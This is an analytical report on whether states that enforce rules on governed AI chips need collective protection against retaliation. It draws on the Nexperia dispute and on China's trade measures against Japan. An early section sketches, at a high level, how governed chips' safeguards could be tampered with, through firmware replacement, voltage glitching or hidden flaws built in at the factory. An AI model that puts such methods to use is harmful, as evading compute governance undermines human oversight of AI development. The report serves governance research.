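# Collective defence against economic coercion for states that enforce AI chip rules

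## Why a state that punishes chip tampering may want protection

Economic coercion means restricting trade, investment or supply, or threatening to, in order to change another state's policy. In collective defence against it, allies share the damage or respond together. Governments have built or proposed such arrangements for oil, sanctions and, more recently, critical minerals, which are materials such as rare earths, gallium and germanium that industry needs and few countries supply. These arrangements may also be useful to states that enforce rules on advanced AI chips. Several researchers have proposed that states jointly set conditions on who may hold these chips and what holders may do with them. If a state penalises a large trading partner for breaking those conditions, the partner may retaliate by restricting minerals, components or access to its market.

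### Governed chips and tampering

AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, and the largest systems need many thousands of them. A governed AI chip comes with conditions on its supply and use, and has built-in safeguards that help to check or enforce those conditions. Engineers call these safeguards hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines them as solutions that advance policy goals through functions embedded in the hardware, and notes that some may need only a software update. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, one such mechanism stops iPhones from installing unauthorised applications, and many video games use another to prevent cheating.

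One safeguard checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Another safeguard is a licence that the chip uses up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. A third safeguard, a limit on fast connections between chips, would keep a buyer from joining them into a cluster large enough to train the most advanced systems.

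Most of this is not yet ready. Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that software-based location checks need only engineering work, while off-switches and on-chip meters that could withstand a determined state still need research. The US Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, was still a bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

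Tampering means altering a governed chip to disable or deceive its safeguards. An owner might replace the chip's internal software so that it ignores an expired licence, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks the licence. A state laboratory could open the chip and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this by hand to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state slipping a hidden flaw into the design or the factory, where it would spread to a whole production run. Since no chip can resist every attack, Ansari proposes that tampering should at least leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. A finding of tampering would then rest on what experts infer from physical traces, so the accused state could dispute it.

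Smuggling is a separate offence from chip tampering, though the two may go together. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to send chips to China. The alleged method did not require tampering with any chips. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes it, dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in at an inspection for machines that had already left.

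### Penalties without a coalition

Avellar and Grunewald stress that verification only detects violations. Someone still has to investigate and impose a penalty. If a state did the tampering, this might fall to a chip governance coalition, a group of states that jointly sets and enforces conditions on the supply and use of advanced AI chips.

The coalition's simplest penalty would be to stop selling the offender new chips. It could also withhold spare parts, software updates and repairs, which would take effect more slowly, as installed machines aged. If the chips needed licences to run, the coalition could decline to renew them; Ansari describes one design in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could close the offender's accounts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,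 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that adds economic sanctions and visa bans.

Penalties on supply could work because so few firms make the essential parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The same concentration exposes their home governments to retaliation, because a punished state could easily work out whose decision had hurt it.

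No coalition has agreed penalties for chip tampering. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which has been adopted. They consider an institution that penalises violations necessary to any agreement, but they analyse only the technical checks. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed treaty is absent. The United States restricts chip exports to China, but it does so under its own law. How coalition members would behave under retaliation therefore has to be inferred from disputes over other goods and issues.

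### Who gains and who pays

If a penalty deters tampering, every member of the coalition is safer, including those that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good because no member can be excluded from it and one member's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that each act in their own interest and face the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more and buys more. Little Atlantis then already has more protection than it would have bought alone, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the larger member pays more than its share.

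Little Atlantis is free-riding, which means it enjoys the benefit of a joint effort and leaves the cost to others. Burden-sharing is the division of that cost among allies, whether by agreement or by default. NATO members' defence spending in 1964 fits the theory loosely. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 and Luxembourg 1.7, but Portugal, one of the smallest economies in the alliance, spent 7.7.

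When someone punishes a rule-breaker, all parties to the rule gain, but only those who impose the sanction bear the cost. Thompson (2009) calls this the sanctioners' dilemma in *The rational enforcement of international law*. Thompson thinks it can be solved when one powerful state gains so much from compliance that it will bear the whole cost itself.

Retaliation makes it harder for allies to settle how to divide costs, because the punished state chooses who bears them. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, each ally decides what to spend, but a retaliating state can concentrate the losses on one member, or on one industry within that member, as the Netherlands found in the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. A small ally may lose more than any theory of large and small contributors would predict.

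The sanctions on Russia show how uneven the costs can be even when no one singles out a victim. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) compares sanctioning states with a model of how they would have fared outside the coalition. Relative to 2019–2021, their consumer prices rose about 7.5 per cent more than the model predicts, while output per person showed no robust loss. Sanctioning states whose dependence on Russian fuel was one standard deviation higher saw prices rise about 2.2 percentage points more and output per person grow almost one percentage point a year more slowly. These figures combine the effects of the sanctions, Russia's supply cuts and other shocks of the war, so they do not show how much of the harm came from retaliation.

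### A rule for the decision to punish

A member's choice comes down to a comparison between what its participation achieves and what participation costs. In symbols, a member punishes if

B > A + q × L × (1 − s) × (1 − k)

The coalition is like a small market whose traders have agreed to stop dealing with anyone who uses false weights. Suppose they catch the miller using them. The baker sells bread to the miller and buys flour from him, so he must decide whether to join the boycott and lose both a customer and a supplier.

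| Symbol | For the baker | For a member of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| B | The part of an honest market's value that would disappear if the baker stayed out | The benefit that depends on its own participation |
| A | The bread that the miller no longer buys | The cost of imposing the penalty, such as lost chip sales |
| q | How much likelier the miller is to cut off the flour because the baker joined | The added chance of retaliation |
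| L | The earnings lost if the flour stops and the baker has no help | The loss if retaliation comes and nothing softens it |
| s | The share of that loss that sacks in the storeroom prevent | The share of the loss that stocks prevent |
| k | The share of the remaining loss that the other traders repay | The share of the remainder that allies repay |

On the right-hand side, L is what retaliation would cost. Stocks prevent a share s of that loss, leaving L × (1 − s), and allies repay a share k of the remainder. The member bears the rest, which the rule multiplies by q, the added chance of retaliation, because retaliation may not happen. The member pays A whether or not it does.

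B is only the part of enforcement's value that would be lost if this member stayed out. If the other members can stop the offender's supply without it, B is close to zero and the member does better to free-ride, however much it values the rule. B is also small if the offender can buy elsewhere, because then joining achieves little. It is largest for a member whose refusal would make the penalty ineffective, such as the only supplier of an essential machine. Thompson gives a reason to count future effects in B as well: an unpunished violation may encourage more violations, until the whole agreement fails.

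Thompson's model has a similar condition, under which a state imposes sanctions when the harm from leaving the violation alone exceeds the material cost of acting, plus a political cost if other states object. The violator has no further turn after the sanction in that game, but the terms in q, L, s and k add one.

### Four kinds of protection

Allies can offer a threatened member consultation, stockpiles, compensation or collective retaliation, and each enters the rule at a different place.

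Consultation does not directly change the value of any symbol. But allies who share warnings and evidence can estimate q and L better, and a member that knows who else will join can judge its own B. Consultation may also help diplomatically. Thompson observes that other states often suspect a sanctioner of selfish motives and punish it for them, and a case that allies have examined together should be harder to dismiss as selfish. However, a member promised only consultation still bears the full loss if retaliation comes.

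Joint stockpiles raise s by an amount that depends on stock cover, meaning how long the stockpile can replace lost supply. If the cut in supply outlasts the stock, the loss returns in full. Stockpiles are also useless against some kinds of retaliation. A gallium stockpile, for example, does not help a farmer or carmaker who has lost an export market.

A compensation scheme, under which allies agree to pay part of the losses, raises k and can cover lost exports as well as lost supplies. In *Brothers in Arms*, Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023) used a trade model to estimate how much money would have to change hands for all members of a sanctions coalition to bear an equal loss of welfare. Their estimate was 4.9 billion dollars for the 2014 sanctions on Russia, with Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia among the main recipients, and 2.9 billion for the 2012 sanctions on Iran. In the version published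 in 2024, the Russian figure barely changed but the Iranian one fell to 591 million, according to the German science news service idw. The United States pays the most in both versions. Allies would have much to dispute if they had to agree on such a payment during a crisis.

Collective retaliation, in which several allies impose counter-measures when one of them is coerced, is meant to act on q by making the punished state expect a joint response and hold back. It is the only one of the four whose main purpose is to prevent the harm, but it has two weaknesses that the others lack. If the threat fails and the allies carry it out, the quarrel may escalate and L may grow. The allies also face the sanctioners' dilemma again, since each would prefer that another ally take on the offender. Much therefore depends on the trigger, the finding or vote that starts a joint response. If the trigger needs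 every ally's consent, the punished state could try to block the response by putting pressure on just one of them.

The protections overlap. Because s and k multiply, a stockpile that prevents nearly all of the loss leaves little for compensation to repay. If the threat of a joint response brings q close to zero, both the stockpile and compensation matter much less. None of the protections reduces A, so a member whose own chip industry would lose more from the penalty than the member gains by taking part will stay out, even with perfect insurance against retaliation.

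### Where the rule falls short

The rule treats a state as a single decision-maker that weighs only national gains and losses. But governments answer to voters and organised industries, and a loss that is small nationally can be ruinous for a single sector. Rios and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that concentrated losses lead to lobbying, evasion, demands for exemptions and pressure to relax sanctions. A state that retaliates with care will try to impose such losses on an industry with good access to ministers or a region that matters at the next election. The government may then refuse to punish even though B exceeds the right-hand side. A government may also punish at a national loss because its voters want it to look firm.

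The quantities are also uncertain. Nobody has observed q for a tampering penalty, and a cautious government may plan for the worst case instead of the average one. Both s and k are partly promises, since the stock still has to reach the factories that need it and the allies still have to pay. Even then, money that allies send to the national treasury helps a component maker only if the government passes it on before the firm runs out of cash.

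## Nexperia: a chip-producing state faces retaliation alone

In autumn 2025 the Netherlands used an emergency law to restrain the Chinese management of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports of the company's finished chips, and European carmakers began to run short. No ally had promised to help the Netherlands, so the case gives some idea of how much retaliation harms a chip-producing state that has none of the four protections.

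### Why one plant in China mattered so much

Nexperia makes transistors and other simple components, often called legacy chips because manufacturers make them with older processes. Cars need them to operate headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, 2026).

Nexperia makes its chips in two stages, which the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, described to parliament in a letter of 19 November 2025, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). Factories in Europe, mainly in Germany and the United Kingdom, make most of the silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. In *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026), Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that more than 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips pass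 through China for this second stage. The head of Nexperia's Chinese arm said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that a single plant in Dongguan accounts for a similar share.

China could therefore stop most of the company's deliveries without touching its European factories. Even a very cheap missing part can delay a whole car, and carmakers could not simply switch to another firm's transistors. Parts for an airbag or a braking system must first pass reliability tests, and Nexperia's chips meet unusually high standards.

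### From the US listing to the Dutch order

Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, acquired a majority of Nexperia in December 2019, before the Netherlands had a general law for screening such purchases. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of organisations to which US firms may not export without a hard-to-obtain licence. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the department feared that Wingtech would divert goods to the Chinese military. The listing did not at first cover Nexperia.

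Nexperia's European managers had been discussing its Chinese ownership with the Dutch government since late 2023. They proposed an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock-market listing, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and was Nexperia's chief executive, rejected the plans.

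On 29 September 2025 the United States adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by firms on the list. The rule covered Nexperia because Wingtech, which was on the list, owned all of it. Evertiq (2025) reported a 60-day grace period, so the restrictions would have taken effect in late November.

The next day, 30 September, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Many news reports called this a seizure. Karremans objected that the state had only taken a supervisory role and that normal production could continue. He kept the order secret until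 12 October, when others disclosed it.

On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, to investigate the firm. The court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. Members of parliament dated the first, provisional suspension to 2 October, while Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025) gives 7 October.

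### The export block and the shortage

On 4 October China's Ministry of Commerce restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. DutchNews dates the restrictions more than a week later, but the Dutch government and Nexperia both give 4 October. China therefore retaliated before the Dutch public knew about the order.

It is harder to establish what China was retaliating against, because the US rule, the Dutch order and the court's first measures all fell within a few days of one another. Tan thinks the US rule was the likely cause. Karremans doubted that his order explained everything, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, the record of a debate in the Dutch lower house on 4 December 2025. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much the order alone raised the chance of retaliation, the quantity q in the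 rule for the decision to punish.

The Chinese measure allowed customers to receive chips only if the authorities granted a licence, and the process was slow and uncertain. The company's Chinese management also stopped following instructions from Nijmegen, and European wafers stopped reaching the Chinese plants. In December Karremans was still trying to get one side to guarantee payment and the other to guarantee delivery.

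By late October Volvo and Volkswagen had warned that factories might soon close. The ministry's letter of 19 November confirms that production stopped at some of Nexperia's customers, but gives no names or totals. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines delivered as usual but were too small to fill the gap. According to Tan, European carmakers found no workaround until January 2026.

Karremans told parliament that companies did not hold stocks for very long, so s in the rule was low. No ally had agreed to repay any losses, so k was zero. Karremans had judged this kind of retaliation unlikely. He regarded export controls as a tool against the spread of weapons, and did not expect a government to use them against a single company.

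The rule counts only the enforcing state's own losses, but much of the damage in this case fell on carmakers in other countries, whose governments had no part in the decision.

### The truce and the Dutch reversal

A deal between the United States and China, to which the Netherlands was not a party, offered a way out of the dispute. Around the end of October, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a one-year truce in their trade war. The United States delayed the Affiliates Rule for a year, China paused its controls on rare earths, and both countries reduced tariffs. As part of the deal, China also committed to resuming trade from Nexperia's plants, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

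A delegation of senior Dutch officials travelled to China in mid-November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. He described China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill". Tan dates the reversal to January 2026, and Vimal (2026) describes the order as withdrawn, but the government's own statement gives 19 November and announces only a suspension. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. China's export control also remained formally in place in December, although the authorities were granting licences.

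Karremans told parliament that he would not have suspended the order without China's gesture. Some members suspected that he had simply followed the deal between Trump and Xi, and he conceded that the deal had "certainly" helped.

China's pressure was only partly successful. On 30 October Wingtech had insisted that any agreement to restart exports must reinstate Zhang, but he remained suspended. The court had suspended him, so the Dutch government could not offer to reinstate him. A chip governance coalition's penalties might likewise be harder to bargain away if an independent body imposed them. But the punished state might then retaliate for longer, since no minister could lift the penalties.

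### The company splits

The dispute continued after the truce. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* reports that a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production.

Both sides took legal action. Wingtech began international arbitration, seeking up to 8 billion dollars, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In August, a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. In November, Nexperia sought 2 billion dollars from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

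On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says fines for disobeying could reach 300 million euros. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors and consider its Chinese subsidiaries separate in practice.

Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia booked one-off losses of 1.18 billion dollars for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, although revenue fell by only about 1 per cent, to 2.04 billion dollars. These losses are a poor measure of the dispute's harm to the Netherlands, because Wingtech still owns Nexperia's shares and now also controls the lost subsidiaries.

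Karremans had argued that Europe was safer while each side needed the other, since the Chinese plants could not run without European wafers. When Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament, asked how long China would take to replace them, Karremans declined to answer in public. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Nexperia's Chinese arm had begun mass production on 12-inch wafers by August 2026, less than 11 months after the cutoff. That timing is based on an executive's remarks in a state newspaper, and starting mass production does not mean the Chinese arm has replaced every European wafer. Nexperia itself is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Allies who plan to withhold a product as a counter-measure should expect their leverage to shrink in the same way once the other side starts looking for substitutes.

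### Two accounts of the Dutch motive

Karremans has always denied acting for the United States. In an earlier letter to parliament, dated 14 October 2025 and also titled *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he wrote that he had decided without instructions from any country and without consulting any. His stated reason was that Zhang was moving money, production capacity and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. He also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites.

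He has not published his evidence, citing national security, but the Enterprise Chamber had similar doubts about Zhang in separate proceedings. According to DutchNews, Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million worth of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. The judges thought this "bordered on recklessness".

The court papers also support a different account. They quote the minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025 at which US officials told Dutch officials that Zhang's position was a problem. According to the minutes, as quoted by ABC17 News, the officials considered it "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" if Nexperia was to be exempt from the Entity List. Karremans issued his order one day after the Affiliates Rule appeared. In a November 2025 statement, the Dutch government listed an exemption from that rule among the things it had been working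 for "from day one".

Both accounts may be partly right. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" and had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. If so, the prospect of US restrictions may have led to the conduct that Karremans wanted to stop, without anyone in Washington asking him to intervene. The court did not rule on his order. In any case, retaliation depends on what the other government believes, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called the intervention "robbery in legal disguise".

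### How far the case resembles a penalty for tampering

The Netherlands was trying to keep Nexperia's factories and knowledge in Europe, not to punish China for breaking an agreed rule. There was no inspectors' report, and no coalition on whose behalf the Netherlands could act. Nexperia's chips were also among the simplest on the market.

The case is also unusual because Karremans told no European government beforehand, fearing that Zhang would hear of the plan and move assets out of reach. Members of a coalition would probably all learn of a tampering finding before anyone imposed a penalty, so they would have time to prepare. They would also be more likely to expect retaliation than Karremans was.

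China's means of retaliation also depended on ownership. It could target Nexperia itself because most of the company's packaging took place in China. A state that had lost its supply of AI chips would have to retaliate by other means, such as restricting mineral exports or market access.

The speed of the retaliation is more likely to recur in a dispute over AI chip rules. China retaliated in four days, while carmakers took about three months to find a workaround. An enforcing state could face a similar gap wherever its industries rely on a part that is slow to replace and that another country can withhold with little harm to itself.

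### What allies did

The Netherlands informed its closest partners immediately after issuing the order. It informed the European Commission once it knew that European industry would be affected. By December, Dutch ministers and officials had held more than 130 conversations with foreign counterparts. Karremans reported broad support for his decision, and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, publicly backed it. The Commission and other partners also supported the Dutch talks with Beijing.

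This consultation came after the fact and was limited to diplomacy. The G7 had set up a platform on economic coercion in 2023, but Tan saw no coordinated response to China's measure.

Dutch politicians disagreed about whether earlier consultation would have helped. Dassen thought the Netherlands would have been in a stronger position against China if Karremans had involved his European colleagues first. Another member, Claire Martens-America, compared this to asking the neighbours' chat group for permission to call the fire brigade while the house burns. Dassen replied that the whole of European industry was now on fire because of the decision. Both had a point, since consulting more governments would have increased the risk of a leak, but those left out then had to deal with a shortage they had not expected.

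The United States, the ally with the most influence over China, had also helped to cause the dispute. Tan warns that countries which bear the cost of US export controls without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. His example is Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that Washington has allowed the company to sell to China. Making it requires Dutch lithography machines that the Netherlands, at considerable cost, has agreed not to sell to China.

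### Could a joint threat have worked?

Tan imagines an alternative in which the United States and its allies issued a joint warning after the Dutch intervention. If Beijing stopped exports of finished Nexperia chips, they would all restrict exports of goods that China finds hard to replace, such as computer-controlled machine tools, chemical precursors and aircraft parts. Faced with this "mutually assured disruption", China might have held back. Tan notes that the United States and the EU together buy more than 30 per cent of China's exports, which gives them plenty of leverage if they act jointly.

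To deter China, the plan would have had to be in place within four days, and an improvised threat would almost certainly have come too late. Most allies had only just learned of the order, and they could hardly have threatened China in public over a decision that the Dutch were keeping secret. The Dutch would also have had little reason to ask for their help, since they did not expect an export block.

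The allies could still have used the threat to get the block lifted. To do so, they would have had to agree on a list of goods, change their national export rules and persuade their own exporters to give up Chinese customers, all in the roughly four weeks between 4 October and the announcement of 1 November. Even then, China could probably have held out for longer than the carmakers, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy a new machine tool can keep using its old ones, while a car plant without transistors soon stops.

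Beijing might have given way to the threat alone if it had believed the allies would carry it out. But Tan himself says that such deterrence is credible only if allies practise it consistently and none of them defects. These allies had no record of doing so, and the sanctioners' dilemma would have made defection tempting.

The events of October offer Tan some support. China tightened its controls on rare earths that month, and Trump responded by threatening much higher tariffs. Exports of Nexperia's chips resumed after China reached a deal with the United States, not after talks with the Netherlands alone, which suggests that economic weight mattered. But the United States also made a concession by delaying the Affiliates Rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threat or the concession did more. The United States was also bargaining for itself, and Nexperia was only one of several issues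 in the deal.

A standing agreement would have had better prospects, because China would have known of the threat before it acted. The allies also had more time than they use in Tan's scenario. US officials had raised Nexperia's position with the Dutch on 12 June, almost four months before the export block. That is slightly longer than carmakers later took to find a workaround, although by then they were under pressure and some chip shipments had already resumed. If governments had warned carmakers in June, they could have built up stocks or begun to test substitutes. But someone would first have had to foresee that a dispute over a company's ownership might lead to a shortage of car parts.

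## The G7 Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion

In May 2023, more than two years before China blocked Nexperia's exports, G7 leaders launched the Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion as a forum for such cases. The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Of the four kinds of protection, the platform mainly offers consultation.

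China has since put pressure on Japan twice, first by banning Japanese seafood and then by restricting minerals. Japan's experience is a fair test of the platform because Japan hosted the summit that created it and had strong reason to use it.

### What the leaders promised in Hiroshima

G7 trade ministers first took up economic coercion in September 2022, according to *Cooperation among Like-Minded Countries on Economic Coercion*, an account by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). At the Hiroshima summit the following May, G7 leaders promised in their *Leaders' Statement on Economic Resilience and Economic Security* (2023) that attempts to weaponise economic dependencies would "fail and face consequences". They did not name China, but the British government was more explicit in its own briefing, DispatchLIVE (2023) reported.

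The leaders gave the platform six functions. The firmest promises concern early warning and rapid information sharing, which members "will use", but the leaders did not specify what members must share or how soon. A government that learns of a coming export ban could withhold the news, since members act only "in accordance with our respective legal systems".

Members also promised to consult each other "regularly", but did not say how often. They did not state that a member under pressure has the right to call a meeting or that the others must attend.

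Joint assessment means that members "collaboratively assess situations", but the leaders did not define coercion, set a standard of evidence or settle who decides when members disagree. An assessment does not automatically trigger any action.

The leaders promised only to "explore" coordinated responses, so a government can keep the promise by discussing a response and then rejecting it. They would counter coercion "where appropriate", and each government decides for itself when that is. The measures are also national, because the leaders planned to use existing ones and develop new ones at their "respective domestic levels".

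The platform's last function is to support states, economies and entities that another country has targeted. Members will coordinate this support "as appropriate". The leaders created no fund and no formula for sharing losses, and they described the support as a demonstration of solidarity, so a public statement of sympathy might meet the commitment. Unless governments agree case by case to provide money, k, the share of the loss that allies repay, stays at zero in the rule for the decision to punish.

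Such vague wording is normal for the G7, whose statements are political commitments rather than treaties. It also made agreement easier among governments with different powers. France, Germany and Italy, for example, cannot impose their own tariffs because the EU sets its members' trade policy.

### What is known about the platform's work

There is little public information about the platform. In October 2023, G7 trade ministers met in Osaka and Sakai and welcomed "the ongoing work by our trade officials" that contributed to it. Japan's summary of that session, which WTO Center reproduced, mentions a lively discussion of coercion but gives no details of the work. In the G7 *Leaders' Statement* (2024), from their June summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders asked the platform to monitor "areas of concern and key threats" and said they planned to use it to address current and emerging cases.

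No public information appears to exist on when the platform meets, who staffs it, what it costs or whether it has ever reached a decision. The G7 presidency rotates each year, so how much attention the platform gets probably depends on which country holds it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because officials comparing notes on which imports their industries cannot replace would not want China to know what they said. But secrecy suits early warning much better than deterrence, because a response cannot deter a government that has never heard of it. The platform may also have prevented some coercion without outsiders knowing, since they can see only the cases where prevention failed.

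### China's ban on Japanese seafood

On 24 August 2023, three months after the Hiroshima summit, Japan began releasing treated water from the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station into the sea. China suspended all imports of Japanese seafood the same day. Hong Kong and Macao stopped imports from ten prefectures, and Russia suspended all imports in October.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concluded that the discharge met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. In its annual list of priorities for trade disputes, METI (2026) argues that the bans probably lack the scientific basis that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require.

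China's stated reason was food safety, so the G7 would first have had to decide whether the ban was coercion. It would be coercion if China meant to make Japan stop the discharge, but a badly founded health measure if China meant only to protect its consumers. The platform may have assessed the ban's purpose, but no one has published a result. A state that punishes chip tampering could face the same difficulty, because the punished state can present its retaliation as a health, customs or national security measure.

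Japan negotiated directly with China to end the ban. In September 2024 the two governments announced that China would take part in extra monitoring under the IAEA and then gradually restore imports. In June 2025, 22 months into the ban, China agreed to accept seafood from all but ten prefectures. By March 2026 laboratories from China and other participating countries had taken samples for this monitoring seven times.

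This did little for exporters, who had to register their facilities again. Japan applied to register about 700 facilities, but only three had completed the process by the end of March 2026, and China had approved none since July 2025. A coercing state can therefore officially lift a ban but still block most of the trade, which makes it harder for allies to say when a dispute is over and when to withdraw any support or counter-measures.

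G7 leaders did publicly endorse Japan's handling of the water as safe and science-based in June 2024, but in a passage on nuclear energy, well away from the one on coercion. METI's account of the dispute covers bilateral talks, WTO committees and the IAEA, but does not mention the platform.

### The mineral restrictions of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, a legal finding that can allow the country to use military force. Beijing reacted angrily. Japanese goods took about two weeks longer than usual to clear Chinese customs in late November, and some Chinese exporters told Japanese buyers that they could no longer ship rare metals, according to Jiji Press' *China Tightens Restrictions on Rare Earth Exports to Japan*.

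On 6 January 2026, China followed with a formal ban on exports to Japan of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military applications) if they were for military users or for anyone else who might add to Japan's military capabilities. METI objects that this last category is so vague that it could cover almost any buyer.

On 24 February China barred exporters, in principle, from selling any dual-use items to 20 Japanese entities. It put another 20 on a watch list and applied stricter licensing to their orders.

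The ban on the first 20 also applies to companies in third countries that hold dual-use items of Chinese origin. If a German firm sold its spare Chinese yttrium to a listed Japanese manufacturer, it would break Chinese rules and might lose its own supply. Allies that want to help a member from their own stocks would have to consider such threats, at least when the stocks came from the coercing state.

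China's foreign ministry denies any coercion. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the controls are lawful and meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). METI thinks a blanket ban that ignores individual transactions has little to do with national security. The timing also suggests that China was punishing Takaichi for her remarks.

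### How much supply Japan lost

The restrictions were selective. Japan's total imports of rare earths from China fell by only 5.7 per cent in January 2026, according to a Mizuho estimate reported by StratNews Global. Shipments of finished rare earth magnets rose at the start of the year. But Jennings and Nurmamat found in customs data that China exported no gallium or germanium to Japan in January or February. In the same months of 2025, it exported about 8,000 kilograms of gallium and 400 kilograms of germanium.

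Heavy rare earths, which help magnets withstand heat, were hit harder. As of June, China had shipped no terbium or dysprosium oxide to Japan since November, according to Business Recorder (2026). Japan has the largest magnet makers outside China. China could harm those firms by withholding the raw material and still supply their carmaker customers by selling finished magnets, although no official has described this as the aim.

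The table brings together the main figures. They come from different customs services and cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Material | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide exported from China to Japan | January–September | −98% |
| Dysprosium raw materials imported by Japan | January–June | −82% |
| Yttrium imported by Japan | January–June | −74% |
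| Unwrought tungsten exported from China to Japan | August | −94.7% |
| Rare earth compounds exported from China to Japan | August | −48% |
| Rare earth magnets exported from China to Japan | August | −17.1% |

The August figures are from China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). The half-year figures are Japanese finance ministry statistics that Nikkei published and Global Times cited in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

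China's exports of yttrium, which factories need for chipmaking equipment and aircraft engines, show most clearly that it singled Japan out. China shipped 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 887 a year earlier. Its yttrium exports worldwide fell by only 26 per cent, and exports to Germany and South Korea rose. These figures are from a Kyodo report carried by Sputnik's Chinese service in *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026).

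Japan's total yttrium imports in the first half of the year were 204 tonnes, far more than China supplied. Other countries probably made up part of the shortfall, though some of this yttrium may have come from China indirectly. Japan had been trying to diversify its suppliers since China last restricted rare earth exports in 2010, but BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites estimates that Japan still relied on China for roughly 60 per cent of its rare earth products.

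China also relaxed some of the pressure by resuming gallium shipments to Japan after a four-month suspension (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

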